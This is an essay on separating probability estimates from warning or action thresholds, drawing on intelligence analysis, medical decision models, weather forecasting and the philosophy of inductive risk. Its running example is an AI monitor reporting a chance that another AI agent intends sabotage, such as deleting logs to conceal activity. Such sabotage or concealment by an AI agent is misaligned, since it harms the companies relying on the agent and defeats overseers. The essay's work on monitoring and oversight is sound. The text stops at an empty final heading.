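# Separating probability estimates from warning decisions in intelligence analysis and AI oversight reporting

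## What is the difference between an estimate and a warning?

In intelligence work, an estimate is a judgment of how probable a defined event is, for example that one country will attack another before the end of the year. A warning is a message meant to make someone consider acting against a threat. Every warning rests on an estimate of some kind, but the decision to issue a warning or act on it also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which the estimate leaves out. Intelligence officers disagree about how strictly to separate estimates from warnings. The same disagreement now matters for AI monitors, AI systems that review what other AI agents or human users do and report suspicious cases to a human overseer.

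Suppose that a monitor sends two overseers the same report, which gives a 12 per cent probability that an agent is hostile, meaning that it intends sabotage or has begun it. Each overseer has the agent at work and can suspend it. At the first overseer's company, the agent sorts old documents, and suspending it for a day costs £5,000. At the second's, it runs the payroll, today is payday, and suspending it costs £40,000. A hostile agent left running would cost either company £100,000, and suspension would prevent that loss. These figures are invented, but they give a cost for each of the four possible outcomes.

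| | Agent is hostile | Agent is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend it | 5 for the first overseer, 40 for the second | 5 for the first, 40 for the second (false alarm) |
| Leave it running | 100 for either (miss) | 0 |

A false alarm is a warning or action when there was no threat. A miss is a real threat that prompted no warning or action.

For the first overseer, suspending the agent means a loss of 5, whatever the agent turns out to be. Leaving it running carries a 12 per cent chance of losing 100, an average loss of 12, so the first overseer suspends it. For the second, suspension means a certain loss of 40, which is more than 12, so the second leaves the agent running. Both decisions are right. The overseers already agree on the 12 per cent estimate, so further argument over the evidence would not bring them to the same decision unless it moved the estimate below 5 per cent or above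 40 per cent.

### The action threshold

We can calculate how far it would have to move. Let p be the probability of hostility. Let F be the loss from acting needlessly, which is the difference between the two cells in the right-hand column (5 for the first overseer and 40 for the second). Let M be the extra loss from failing to act against a real threat, which is the difference between the two cells in the left-hand column (100 − 5 = 95 for the first and 100 − 40 = 60 for the second).

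Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs F. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, and that mistake costs M. So acting is the cheaper choice on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Multiply out the right-hand side and bring the terms with p together:

p × (F + M) > F

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. For the first overseer it is 5 / (5 + 95), or 5 per cent, and for the second it is 40 / (40 + 60), or 40 per cent. The monitor's 12 per cent is above the first threshold and below the second.

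Medical researchers know this as the threshold model. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version, by Pauker and Kassirer, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat with no further test available. The threshold is 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the same formula, with B in place of M and H in place of F. The paper then adds a weight for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. In this version, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold, on the same test results.

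*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat. The doctor first judges how probable a streptococcal infection is, then decides whether the benefits of an antibiotic outweigh its harms. These steps may be hard to tell apart because one person does both, often by intuition. In AI oversight, a monitor can estimate the probability and leave the decision to an overseer.

When the threshold is low, it can be right to act against a threat that probably isn't there. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats the same problem for computer classifiers, which should choose whichever answer has the lowest expected cost. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit-card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also shows that the decision depends on a single number. Multiplying both F and M by ten leaves the threshold unchanged,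 so an overseer doesn't need to measure the harm of sabotage in absolute terms, only to know how many needless suspensions would be as bad as one miss. That number is 19 for the first overseer and 1.5 for the second.

The costs need to be measured from a common baseline, and Elkan warns that people easily get this wrong. If the second overseer enters the whole 100 as M, forgetting that suspension would have cost 40 in that case too, the threshold comes out at 29 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

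The weight given to each kind of error affects only the threshold, so one set of probabilities can serve people with very different stakes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate? (2026)* applies the rule to deciding whether to keep a deceased donor's kidney on its normal allocation sequence or route it off. The researchers fix the weight of one error at 1 and give the other seven values between 0.1 and 9. As the second weight rises, the threshold falls from 91 per cent to 10 per cent, while the model's estimates stay the same.

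An overseer may well have a third choice, which is to look more closely. More choices bring more thresholds. In a heart-failure example in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning (2025)*, the system decides "no" by itself below 5 per cent, decides "yes" by itself from 80 per cent up, and sends everyone in between to manual review. Those cut-offs fit a miss that costs as much as 20 reviews and a false alarm that costs as much as five. Take the review away and a single threshold remains, at 20 per cent. (The derivation assumes that the reviewers make no errors, which is generous.)

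### Calibration and base rates

All of this assumes that events given a 12 per cent probability happen about 12 per cent of the time. Probabilities that match frequencies in this way are called calibrated. A single outcome cannot show whether probabilities are calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think (2025)* gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 per cent and then loses. The judgment may have been bad or the general may have been unlucky, and only a large number of such judgments can distinguish the two.

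The article goes on to examine such a batch. Nearly 1,900 military and civilian officials, from more than forty NATO allies and partners, estimated the chances that various statements were true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Their 50,408 numerical answers included these:

| Stated probability | Share true if calibrated | Share actually true |
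|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 57 per cent |

An overseer with a threshold of 20 per cent who relied on these officials would ignore the statements they rated 10 per cent likely to be true, although nearly a third of those were true. An overseer with a threshold of 80 per cent would act on the statements rated 90 per cent likely and be wrong 43 per cent of the time. The survey measured quick intuitions, not finished intelligence work, and people can also be underconfident, as Canadian intelligence analysts generally were in a study of 1,514 forecasts cited in the same article.

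A cost-based threshold is only as good as the probabilities an overseer compares with it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise (2026)* tested this on automated decision models, with a wrong automatic action costing as much as ten reviews, which puts the threshold at 90 per cent. With a well-calibrated model, using that threshold cost 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to earlier cases. With a poorly calibrated model, it cost 0.99, and rescaling the model's scores reduced this only to 0.79. In principle, the remedy is to correct the stated probabilities before applying the threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers (2025)* proves that no other rule based on the stated probability alone has a higher expected value.

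*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities (2025)* points out that a monitor serving one overseer with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. Above and below it, putting the cases in the right order is enough. If the relative harm from misses and false alarms changes, or is different for a second overseer, the probabilities must also be accurate at other points on the scale.

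Probability estimates also have to fit the base rate where the monitor is used, which is how common the threat is among all the cases under watch, before any evidence on a particular case. Suppose that 1 agent in 100 is hostile, and that the evidence against one agent raises its probability of being hostile to 12 per cent. Where only 1 agent in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives 1.3 per cent, which is too low for even the first overseer to suspend the agent. Where 5 in 100 are hostile, it gives about 42 per cent, and both overseers should suspend the agent. In each case the evidence multiplies the odds of hostility by 13.5. Elkan proves the general formula for this conversion, assuming that hostile cases look the same in both places and that harmless cases do too.

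Intelligence analysts face the same difficulty, usually without a count of past cases to start from. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo (2002) describes how they can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability as evidence arrives. They might begin at 20 per cent for a full attack, 30 per cent for a limited one and 50 per cent for none, then adjust these odds with each new piece of evidence. Grabo notes that two analysts who begin with different odds tend to finish with different odds, even when they interpret the later evidence the same way.

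### Likelihood, confidence, severity and recommendation

A report of suspected hostility can contain four separate things, which writers often merge into one phrase such as "high risk".

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable the event is | 12 per cent |
| Confidence | How solid the basis of the estimate is | Low, if the monitor saw only part of the agent's activity |
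| Severity | How much harm the event would do if it were real | A loss of 100 |
| Recommended action | What the reader should do | Suspend the agent |

"High risk" could mean a 60 per cent chance of a small loss or a 2 per cent chance of ruin. These call for different responses, and a reader cannot tell from the label which is meant. The US Department of Defense's *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), a directive on how the department organises warning, separates likelihood from consequence in one passage, which gives a rise in either as a reason to change what intelligence the services collect.

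A severe enough threat can justify action even when it is unlikely. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, thinks the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet if it had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. Under the formula, dispersing the fleet at 10 per cent is justified only if a missed attack would have been at least nine times as bad as a needless dispersal, which seems a safe assumption. Grabo is also firm that analysts should not report the worst case every time, because they would soon lose all credibility.

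It matters exactly which event the probability refers to. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability of the disease and again in the value of treating it. The same mistake can occur in AI monitoring. If "hostile" means "will do serious damage", the probability that an agent is hostile already accounts for the chance that it fails. An overseer who then reduces the estimated loss because a hostile agent might fail counts that chance twice.

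Confidence is the hardest of the four to place. One estimate of 12 per cent might rest on ten thousand similar cases and another on a single odd line in a log. If the decision cannot wait, the formula gives the same answer for both. But another hour of checking could easily change the second estimate and would barely change the first, so low confidence is a reason to investigate further when there is time. A single figure can also hide disagreement among analysts. Grabo describes groups in which one analyst puts the chance of an attack at 60 to 80 per cent, another at 35 to 45 and a third at 10 to 20, and says such a spread is not unusual in warning problems. The midpoints of these ranges average about 42 per cent, which falls within only one analyst's range.

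Only the recommendation requires F. "Suspend the agent" is good advice for the first overseer but bad advice for the second, and a monitor without information about payday cannot distinguish between the two cases.

### Estimates and warning in intelligence services

Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, finds that American intelligence organisations have used the word "warning" inconsistently over time and across agencies. A formal estimate is a paper that the agencies have agreed on, such as the one of 19 September 1962, which concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. The United States discovered the missiles there the next month. Warning intelligence has a narrower purpose. Grabo, who specialised in it for the US government for some thirty years, describes a continuous search for signs that a hostile state or group is preparing to act, ending in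 a judgment on whether there is a threat that policymakers should hear about.

Grabo regards that judgment as an assessment of probabilities, which makes it an estimate in the sense used here. But she says a warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker" and should be convincing enough to produce action. Her main illustration is the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950. American and allied forces first detected Chinese troops there around 26 October. On 15 November an interagency committee's estimate of the likelihood of major intervention was high enough for Grabo to call it substantial warning. But no one acted on it by halting the advance towards the Chinese border, and the offensive came on 26 November.

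Cuba shows how high the threshold for acting can be. Grabo writes that even if the September estimate had called the missiles highly likely, President Kennedy could not have confronted the Soviet Union without hard evidence that they were in Cuba or on their way. By her account, then, 10 per cent would probably have been enough to move ships out of a harbour, but "highly likely" would not have been enough for a confrontation between nuclear powers. Both thresholds depended on the consequences of acting, and no study of Japanese or Soviet intentions could have produced them. Grabo grants that policymakers may have compelling reasons for more restraint than intelligence officers would like, because mobilisation is expensive, alarms the public and might provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

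Someone still has to set the threshold. A monitor that sends an alert without the probability whenever the chance of hostility reaches 10 per cent sets it for both overseers. The first never hears of the cases between 5 and 10 per cent, in which suspension would have been justified. The second receives every case between 10 and 40 per cent, in which it would not, and cannot tell them from the serious ones. Sending the probability avoids both errors if the overseers understand it, know how much harm a needless suspension or a missed threat would do, and decide in time. Busy people may do none of these things, in which case the simple alert might have served them better. Whether the threshold should be set by the person who estimates the threat or the person who bears the consequences of acting on it therefore depends partly on values and partly on how people respond to probabilities in practice.

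## Why not build caution into the probability itself?

An overseer who fears missing a threat could keep the calibrated estimate of 12 per cent and act at a low threshold. The overseer could instead believe, or have the monitor report, that hostility is more likely than the evidence shows, and act when it looks probable. For one person making one decision, both approaches have the same result.

The inequality behind the action threshold, p × M > (1 − p) × F, rearranges to

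p / (1 − p) × M / F > 1

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds of hostility, and odds of 1 mean a 50 per cent chance. An overseer can therefore multiply the odds by M/F and suspend any agent whose adjusted odds are above 1. For the overseer of the filing agent, M/F is 19, which turns 12 per cent into 72 per cent, so the agent is suspended. For the payroll overseer, M/F is 1.5, which turns 12 per cent into 17 per cent, so the agent keeps running. The overseers reached the same decisions when they left the estimate at 12 per cent and used thresholds of 5 and 40 per cent. Someone who saw only the suspensions couldn't tell which method they had used.

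### Error management theory

Some psychologists think human minds have caution built into their beliefs. In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory, which holds that if one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than the opposite kind over many generations, natural selection should have favoured minds that lean towards the less harmful mistake. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, conclude that some biases in how people process information are not flaws.

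In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) consider an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks outnumber snakes nine to one. Moving away from a stick does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a snake does up to 50. If the harm is 50, the animal should move even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times as well as a snake. Because sticks are also nine times as common, this means moving when the chance of a snake is only about 2 per cent. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse named this the smoke detector principle, because a smoke detector can be set correctly and still go off over burnt toast.

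The calculation requires the animal to move, but not to believe that it has seen a snake. Haselton and Nettle count "behaving or reasoning as if" something were true as believing it. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object that this conflates behaviour with belief. They argue that behaviour should be biased when one kind of error does more harm than the other, but that the beliefs behind it can be perfectly accurate.

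In their example, George Clooney is in a bar and knows that 2 per cent of women would welcome an approach from him. Missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than being slapped that a 1 per cent chance of success would be enough to justify an approach. He therefore approaches every woman he meets, and looks deluded when 98 per cent of them slap him, even though his estimate of the odds is exactly right.

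People also tend to hear approaching sounds as closer than they are. Haselton and Nettle explain this as useful caution, since it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that estimating the arrival time correctly and getting ready early would be better still. The consequences of being early or late should affect when a person moves, but they don't change when the object will arrive.

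Cautious behaviour reveals little about the beliefs behind it. A person may avoid the worse error because the danger seems probable, because this seems to be a situation where one error is worse than the other, or because the difference seems very large. Infinitely many combinations of these beliefs produce the same choices. A monitor that raises many alerts may likewise be assigning high probabilities or using a low threshold, and the number of alerts doesn't show which.

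Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, tried to separate the effects of costs and beliefs in an experiment with 670 people in Zurich. The task was to guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. It was red one time in three, and each guesser saw a private hint that was right 60 per cent of the time. In some sessions either mistake cost 6 francs, while in others guessing blue when the state was red cost 12.

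A calibrated guesser who sees a red hint puts the chance of red at 43 per cent. When both mistakes bring the same loss, the threshold for guessing red is 50 per cent, so the best guess is blue. When missing red brings twice the loss of missing blue, the threshold drops to 33 per cent and the best guess is red, although the hint and the estimate haven't changed. Real guessers followed this pattern less exactly, but their red guesses still rose from 16.9 to 58.8 per cent. The researchers also tried to trigger a bias towards seeing hidden agents by describing the gains and losses under red as rewards and punishments. This had no detectable effect, though they concede that the wording may have been too weak. The experiment recorded only guesses, so it can't rule out that people overestimated the chance of red. But it shows that a modest change in losses can make people's guesses much more cautious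 without anyone trying to alter their beliefs.

### Several users

The equivalence no longer holds once a second person reads the estimate. Suppose that the monitor triples the odds of hostility before it reports them, so that 12 per cent becomes 29 per cent. The filing overseer, whose threshold is 5 per cent, still suspends the agent, and the payroll overseer, whose threshold is 40 per cent, still leaves it running. But an overseer who would lose 20 from suspension and 100 from sabotage has a threshold of 20 per cent. The padded figure leads this overseer to suspend the agent, accepting a loss of 20 to avoid an average loss of 12. Anyone else whose threshold lies between 12 and 29 per cent also loses by the padding, to varying degrees.

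If the overseers knew the multiplier, they could undo the padding by dividing the odds by three, but then the padding would achieve nothing. If they only suspect padding, they have to guess how much to discount the estimate. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) describes how this can escalate in courtship, where one side overestimates, the other compensates, and the first has to overestimate further. The same escalation could happen between a monitor's developers and its overseers.

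Weather forecasters have worked on the problem of many users since at least the 1920s. In their standard tool, the cost-loss model, a user can either pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. Protecting is cheaper on average when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. This ratio is the action threshold again, with C in place of F and L in place of F + M. Wilks writes in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* that the meteorologist Gringorten derived an equivalent model in 1950 to show why forecasters and decision makers should have separate roles, and how probabilities make this possible.

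The ratios vary a lot in practice. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for road gritting. A forecaster who inflated the chance of frost to get the roads gritted in time would still be giving orchard owners the wrong number.

Some forecasters give only a yes or a no instead of a probability. Wilks has a worked example in which calibrated forecasts run from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten and bad weather comes on 30 per cent of days. A second forecaster has the same information but says "bad weather" only when the chance is 50 per cent or more. The table shows the average daily loss for three users, each of whom loses 100 when bad weather comes and they haven't protected against it.

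| Cost of protecting | Ignoring forecasts | Following the yes-or-no forecast | Using the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 30 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| 80 | 30 | 32.8 | 29.1 |

The yes-or-no forecast is as good as the probabilities only for the user whose ratio matches the forecaster's cut-off. The other two would do better to ignore it and either always protect, if protection costs 10, or never protect, if it costs 80. Wilks says such a forecaster is "usurping the role of the decision makers" without knowing their economic situation.

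Calibrated probabilities can't do worse than a yes-or-no forecast, because anyone who has them can recreate that forecast by acting at the forecaster's cut-off, and can pick a better cut-off if there is one. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy compared the two kinds of forecast across the whole range of cost-loss ratios. He found that unreliable probabilities can lose their advantage for some users, but mostly keep it when the unreliability is moderate.

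Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson studied forecasts of rain five days ahead that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made in the winter of 2001–02. A single yes-or-no forecast gave users with ratios around 0.3 up to 40 per cent of the benefit of perfect foresight, but gave no benefit to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF also ran an ensemble, which is a set of runs of the same weather model from slightly different starting points. Probabilities from the ensemble gave every user more benefit than the single forecast did, as long as each used their own ratio as the threshold for acting. ECMWF's *Decisions, decisions* reports that the ensemble also beats the centre's single high-resolution forecast at every ratio.

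A guide to checking forecasts from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when missing it would have serious consequences. This seems right if the forecast is a yes or a no and everyone who relies on it runs an airport. But it amounts to setting a low warning threshold for one kind of user. The forecaster can forecast fog when the chance is 10 per cent without claiming that the chance is 60 per cent.

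The basic cost-loss model assumes that protection always works and that one day's loss has no effect on the next. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds losses that build on each other and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and finds that these additions often change how much a forecast is worth. They make the threshold harder to choose, but they don't make a padded probability any easier to use.

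### Stacking

Several systems and people may handle an estimate before it reaches an overseer. Suppose a monitor puts the chance of hostility at 5 per cent and doubles the odds to be safe. A second system, which ranks the monitor's reports, doubles the odds again, and so does the analyst who writes the summary.

| Stage | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Evidence alone | 5 per cent |
| After the monitor | 10 per cent |
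| After the ranking system | 17 per cent |
| After the analyst | 30 per cent |

None of these steps looks reckless, and each handler may be unaware of the others. The overseer sees 30 per cent and may assume it reflects the strength of the evidence. If the overseer also doubles the odds out of caution, the figure reaches 46 per cent, and the payroll agent is shut off on payday because of a suspicion that started at 5 per cent.

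Padding also makes it easy to count the harm of a miss twice. Suppose the monitor multiplies the odds by the filing overseer's 19, and the overseer, who doesn't know this, applies the usual 5 per cent threshold. The overseer will then suspend agents whose real chance of being hostile is as low as 0.3 per cent. At a real chance of 1 per cent, suspension causes a loss of 5 to avoid an average loss of 1.

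Efferson and colleagues simulated something similar with chains of 201 decision makers. Each one saw a private signal and all the earlier choices in the chain, and none knew of any bias in how they or the others read the signals. Without a bias, beliefs moved towards the truth on average. A strong enough bias drove them away from it, and with a weaker one they mostly moved towards it but stopped short. The decision makers passed on choices instead of numbers, so the comparison with a reporting chain is loose, but in both cases people later in the chain can't correct for a bias they don't know about.

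### More choices, new evidence and track records

Padding the probability can lead even a single overseer with an honest monitor to the wrong decision once there is more than one way to respond to a threat. Suppose the payroll overseer has a third option, having someone check the agent's payments, which costs 4 and halves the loss if the agent is hostile. Checking now has the lowest expected cost between 8 and 72 per cent, with suspension best above that range and no action best below it. If padding triples the odds, a true 50 per cent becomes 75, so the overseer suspends the agent at a cost of 40, when checking would have cost 29 on average. A true 3 per cent becomes 8.5, so the overseer pays for checks that aren't worth having.

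Raising the estimated probability of one danger out of caution also lowers the estimates for others, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose there is a 12 per cent chance that an agent's odd behaviour is hostile, a 40 per cent chance that it is a fault and a 48 per cent chance that it is harmless. Tripling the odds of hostility lowers the estimated chance of a fault to 32 per cent. If a repair is worth making when the chance of a fault is above 35 per cent, the overseer will now wrongly skip it.

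A padded probability also goes out of date when the consequences of acting change. After payday, suspension does less harm, so the payroll overseer's threshold falls. The overseer can still use a calibrated 12 per cent, but not a number that someone padded to suit the previous day's conditions. Wilks describes a model of a lettuce farm in which the chance of rain that makes irrigation worthwhile changes with the date and soil moisture over a 62-day season. A farmer who built the costs into the forecast would have to distort it differently every day.

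Padding the estimate causes trouble when new evidence arrives, even for the filing overseer, who would have acted on the original report either way. Suppose a check of the logs finds evidence that is five times as likely if the agent is harmless as if it is hostile. The calibrated estimate falls from 12 per cent to 2.7 per cent, below the 5 per cent threshold, and the agent can go back to work. The padded estimate falls from 29 per cent to only 7.6 per cent, so the agent stays suspended at a cost of £5,000 a day.

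Finally, padding makes it harder to judge the monitor's accuracy from its record. If it reports a 29 per cent probability of hostility for each of a hundred agents when the calibrated figure is 12 per cent, its developers will find about 12 hostile agents where they expected 29. Richardson describes the usual repair, which is to replace each stated probability with the observed frequency. But that would change the 29 back to 12 and remove the caution along with the error. To keep the caution, the developers would have to leave the mismatch uncorrected, which could conceal a real fault in how the monitor interprets evidence. With a separate warning threshold, they can correct the estimates and stay just as cautious.

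### When a biased belief could still win

All this assumes that an accurate belief is available and that whoever holds it can weigh the harm from each possible mistake in time, but neither is guaranteed. Johnson and colleagues make the best case for biased belief. Someone crossing a road does well to act as if a car is coming, and a built-in bias can produce this caution without any calculation. People often can't track how likely or how harmful their mistakes are, and working this out is slow and can introduce more errors. A bias may be quicker, take less mental effort and evolve more easily from what was already there. Natural selection can also get stuck on a solution that is better than any similar one, even if a very different one would be better still.

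McKay and Efferson accept this in principle. If a constraint makes people misjudge when a sound will arrive, it is better for them to expect it too early than too late. But they want an account of the constraint, which they say Haselton and Nettle didn't give. In *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, Marshall, Trimmer and co-workers make a related distinction between biases in cognition, which can be optimal, and biases in outcomes, which cannot.

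The value of building in caution may depend on how many decision-makers work together. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals acting alone or in small cooperative groups evolved a starting bias towards the safer answer when misses did more harm than false alarms. Large cooperative groups evolved almost none, because pooling their observations let them catch the real threats and still reject most of the false ones. This suggests that a bias partly substitutes for information, and is less useful to anyone who can get more information.

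An inherited bias also reflects how harmful each kind of error was in the past, and Johnson and colleagues warn that it may do damage where that has changed. Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, proposes that people also evolved an ability to bias themselves, guided by experience and by what others tell them. That would make the bias more flexible and, to that extent, more like a threshold. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson, however, argues that error management theory fits the data on unrealistic optimism poorly and that some of the data count against it.

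Johnson and colleagues also cite a version of the argument for international relations, made by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 1998. Tetlock reasoned that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' aggression and arm itself than to assume they are harmless and be attacked. He may be right, but the benefit comes from the arms. A government that put the chance of attack at 10 per cent and thought this enough to justify rearming would be just as well defended, and would have a better estimate when deciding whether to negotiate.

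An AI monitor has much less reason than a pedestrian to build caution into its probability, because a computer can store a probability and a threshold separately with almost no extra computation, even when it must block an action within milliseconds. Human overseers are probably more limited. A hurried overseer may treat anything under 50 per cent as a no, and would then make the right decision about the filing agent if shown a padded 72 per cent, but not if shown the monitor's actual estimate of 12 per cent. An alert that goes off at 5 per cent would also lead to the right decision, and the monitor could still keep the 12 per cent on file for the next reader.

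## Can an estimator avoid judging what errors cost?

An AI monitor can store a probability and a threshold separately, but someone has to estimate the probability first. Many philosophers of science think nobody can do this without judging which mistakes would be worse. This is called the argument from inductive risk, where "inductive risk" means the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

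### Rudner and Jeffrey

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also asks how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

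Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants it for children and a vet wants it for pet monkeys, and the probability may be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for both uses will mislead one of them. If the scientist applies the children's standard to both, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey's scientist gives them the same probability and lets each decide, as the monitor did with the two overseers.

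Rudner anticipated this answer. He argued that anyone who finds that the probability is 12 per cent is accepting the hypothesis that it is 12 per cent, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a judgment about how serious an error would be. Jeffrey responded that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view, and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it.

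How much is at stake in Rudner's objection can be worked out. Let T be the action threshold. The two average losses that it balances, p × M and (1 − p) × F, differ by

(F + M) × (p − T)

This is what an overseer loses on average by making the wrong choice (ignoring the sign). A misstated probability changes the choice only if T lies between the stated figure and the correct one. So an estimate that is wrong by one percentage point costs an overseer at most 1 per cent of F + M on average. For both overseers F + M is £100,000, so either can lose at most £1,000. If a monitor instead called agents hostile above 50 per cent and harmless below, the filing overseer, whose threshold is 5 per cent, could lose nearly £45,000 on average by trusting it about an agent just under 50 per cent.

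Rudner is right, then, that settling on a number carries a risk. The risk shrinks as the number gets more accurate, but it doesn't disappear. When F + M is the harm from a nuclear war, a difference of one percentage point matters a great deal. The philosopher Heather Douglas made this point in 2009, writing that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment".

In the early 1960s Isaac Levi defended scientists differently, by distinguishing deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. He thought only the second depends on how much harm an error would do. On his view, the filing overseer can believe that the agent is harmless and suspend it anyway. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Levi nor Jeffrey, but notes that the two can't both be right, since Levi holds that scientists accept hypotheses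 and Jeffrey denies it.

Levi's distinction is easier to maintain in a laboratory than in an intelligence agency, where other people soon plan around an analyst's conclusions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, repairs Rudner's reply to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions. An analyst may find that she is about 20 per cent sure without having chosen to be, but she does choose to publish the figure, and that choice has consequences for whoever reads it.

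### Choices made before there is a number

Douglas also looked at the choices scientists make before they reach a result. In her main example, researchers feed dioxin to rats to see whether it causes liver cancer. They have to set a level of statistical significance, and lowering the risk of a false positive raises the risk of a false negative. Pathologists then have to classify borderline tissue samples. Calling them all cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may lead regulators to be too strict, while calling them all harmless may lead regulators to be too lax. The researchers must also decide whether to assume that dioxin is safe below some dose.

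Intelligence analysts and the developers of AI monitors face choices like these. Suppose an agent has deleted a log file, and the rest of the record doesn't show whether this was concealment or routine tidying. Treating it as concealment gives an estimated 20 per cent probability of hostility, while treating it as tidying gives 6 per cent. A developer who worries about sabotage might choose the first reading without noticing that the worry influenced them.

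The monitor can report both figures and say what the difference depends on. The filing overseer will suspend the agent either way, because both figures are above 5 per cent, and the payroll overseer will leave it running, because both are below 40 per cent. The ambiguity affects only overseers with thresholds between 6 and 20 per cent, and they can decide for themselves how to treat it. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* likewise proposes counting all the borderline tissue samples one way, then all the other way, to get upper and lower bounds on the risk of error.

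Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, turns this into a general method. The value-free ideal is that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. Betz thinks scientists can keep to it by weakening their claims until the evidence puts them beyond reasonable doubt, as secure as the statement that coal burns. They can give a range, make a finding conditional on an assumption, or say only that something is possible. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance for its report authors. It lists six levels of understanding, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full probability distribution, and matches the form of the finding to the level.

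However, a claim can be secure and still useless. An estimate of "between 1 and 90 per cent" is almost certainly right about the agent, but neither overseer can act on it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, point out that the aim of informing people conflicts with the aim of avoiding error, and that no formal method determines how to balance them. Analysts who run several models still have to choose which ones and how many. Reporting every alternative also quickly becomes impractical, since ten ambiguous items with two readings each produce 1,024 combinations.

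So Betz's method works well for a few choices that an analyst knows about, but much less well for the many that nobody lists. Philosophers haven't settled the wider dispute over the value-free ideal. Elliott's *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal* concludes that the ideal is very hard to maintain in its traditional form, while Uygun Tunç and Tunç's *Inductive Risk* (2025) criticises the two main premises of the argument against it.

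### Rounding a probability to a word

Many organisations require analysts to state likelihood on an official scale with only a few steps. Steele argues that converting a belief into the required form is itself a value judgment. For example, US intelligence agencies call 5 to 20 per cent "very unlikely" and 20 to 45 per cent "unlikely". If readers take each phrase to mean the middle of its band, they will interpret an estimate near 20 per cent as either 12.5 or 32.5 per cent, depending on which phrase the analyst uses.

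| Reader's action threshold | Told 19 per cent | Told "very unlikely" | Told 21 per cent | Told "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent | Acts | Doesn't act | Acts | Acts |
| 30 per cent | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Doesn't act | Acts |

Each reader makes a different decision at 19 per cent than at 21 per cent when given the words, which neither does when given the numbers. If £100,000 is at stake, as it was for the overseers, the first reader loses £4,000 on average by not acting at 19 per cent, and the second loses £9,000 on average by acting at 21 per cent.

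An analyst whose belief is around 20 per cent will mislead the first reader by writing "very unlikely" and the second by writing "unlikely". More thought about the evidence may not help, because the evidence supports 20 per cent. The analyst has to favour one reader over the other, as Jeffrey's scientist does with the doctor and the vet. Writing "about 20 per cent" solves the problem here, since rounding to the nearest whole number can cost either reader at most £500.

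### Which cases are worth reporting?

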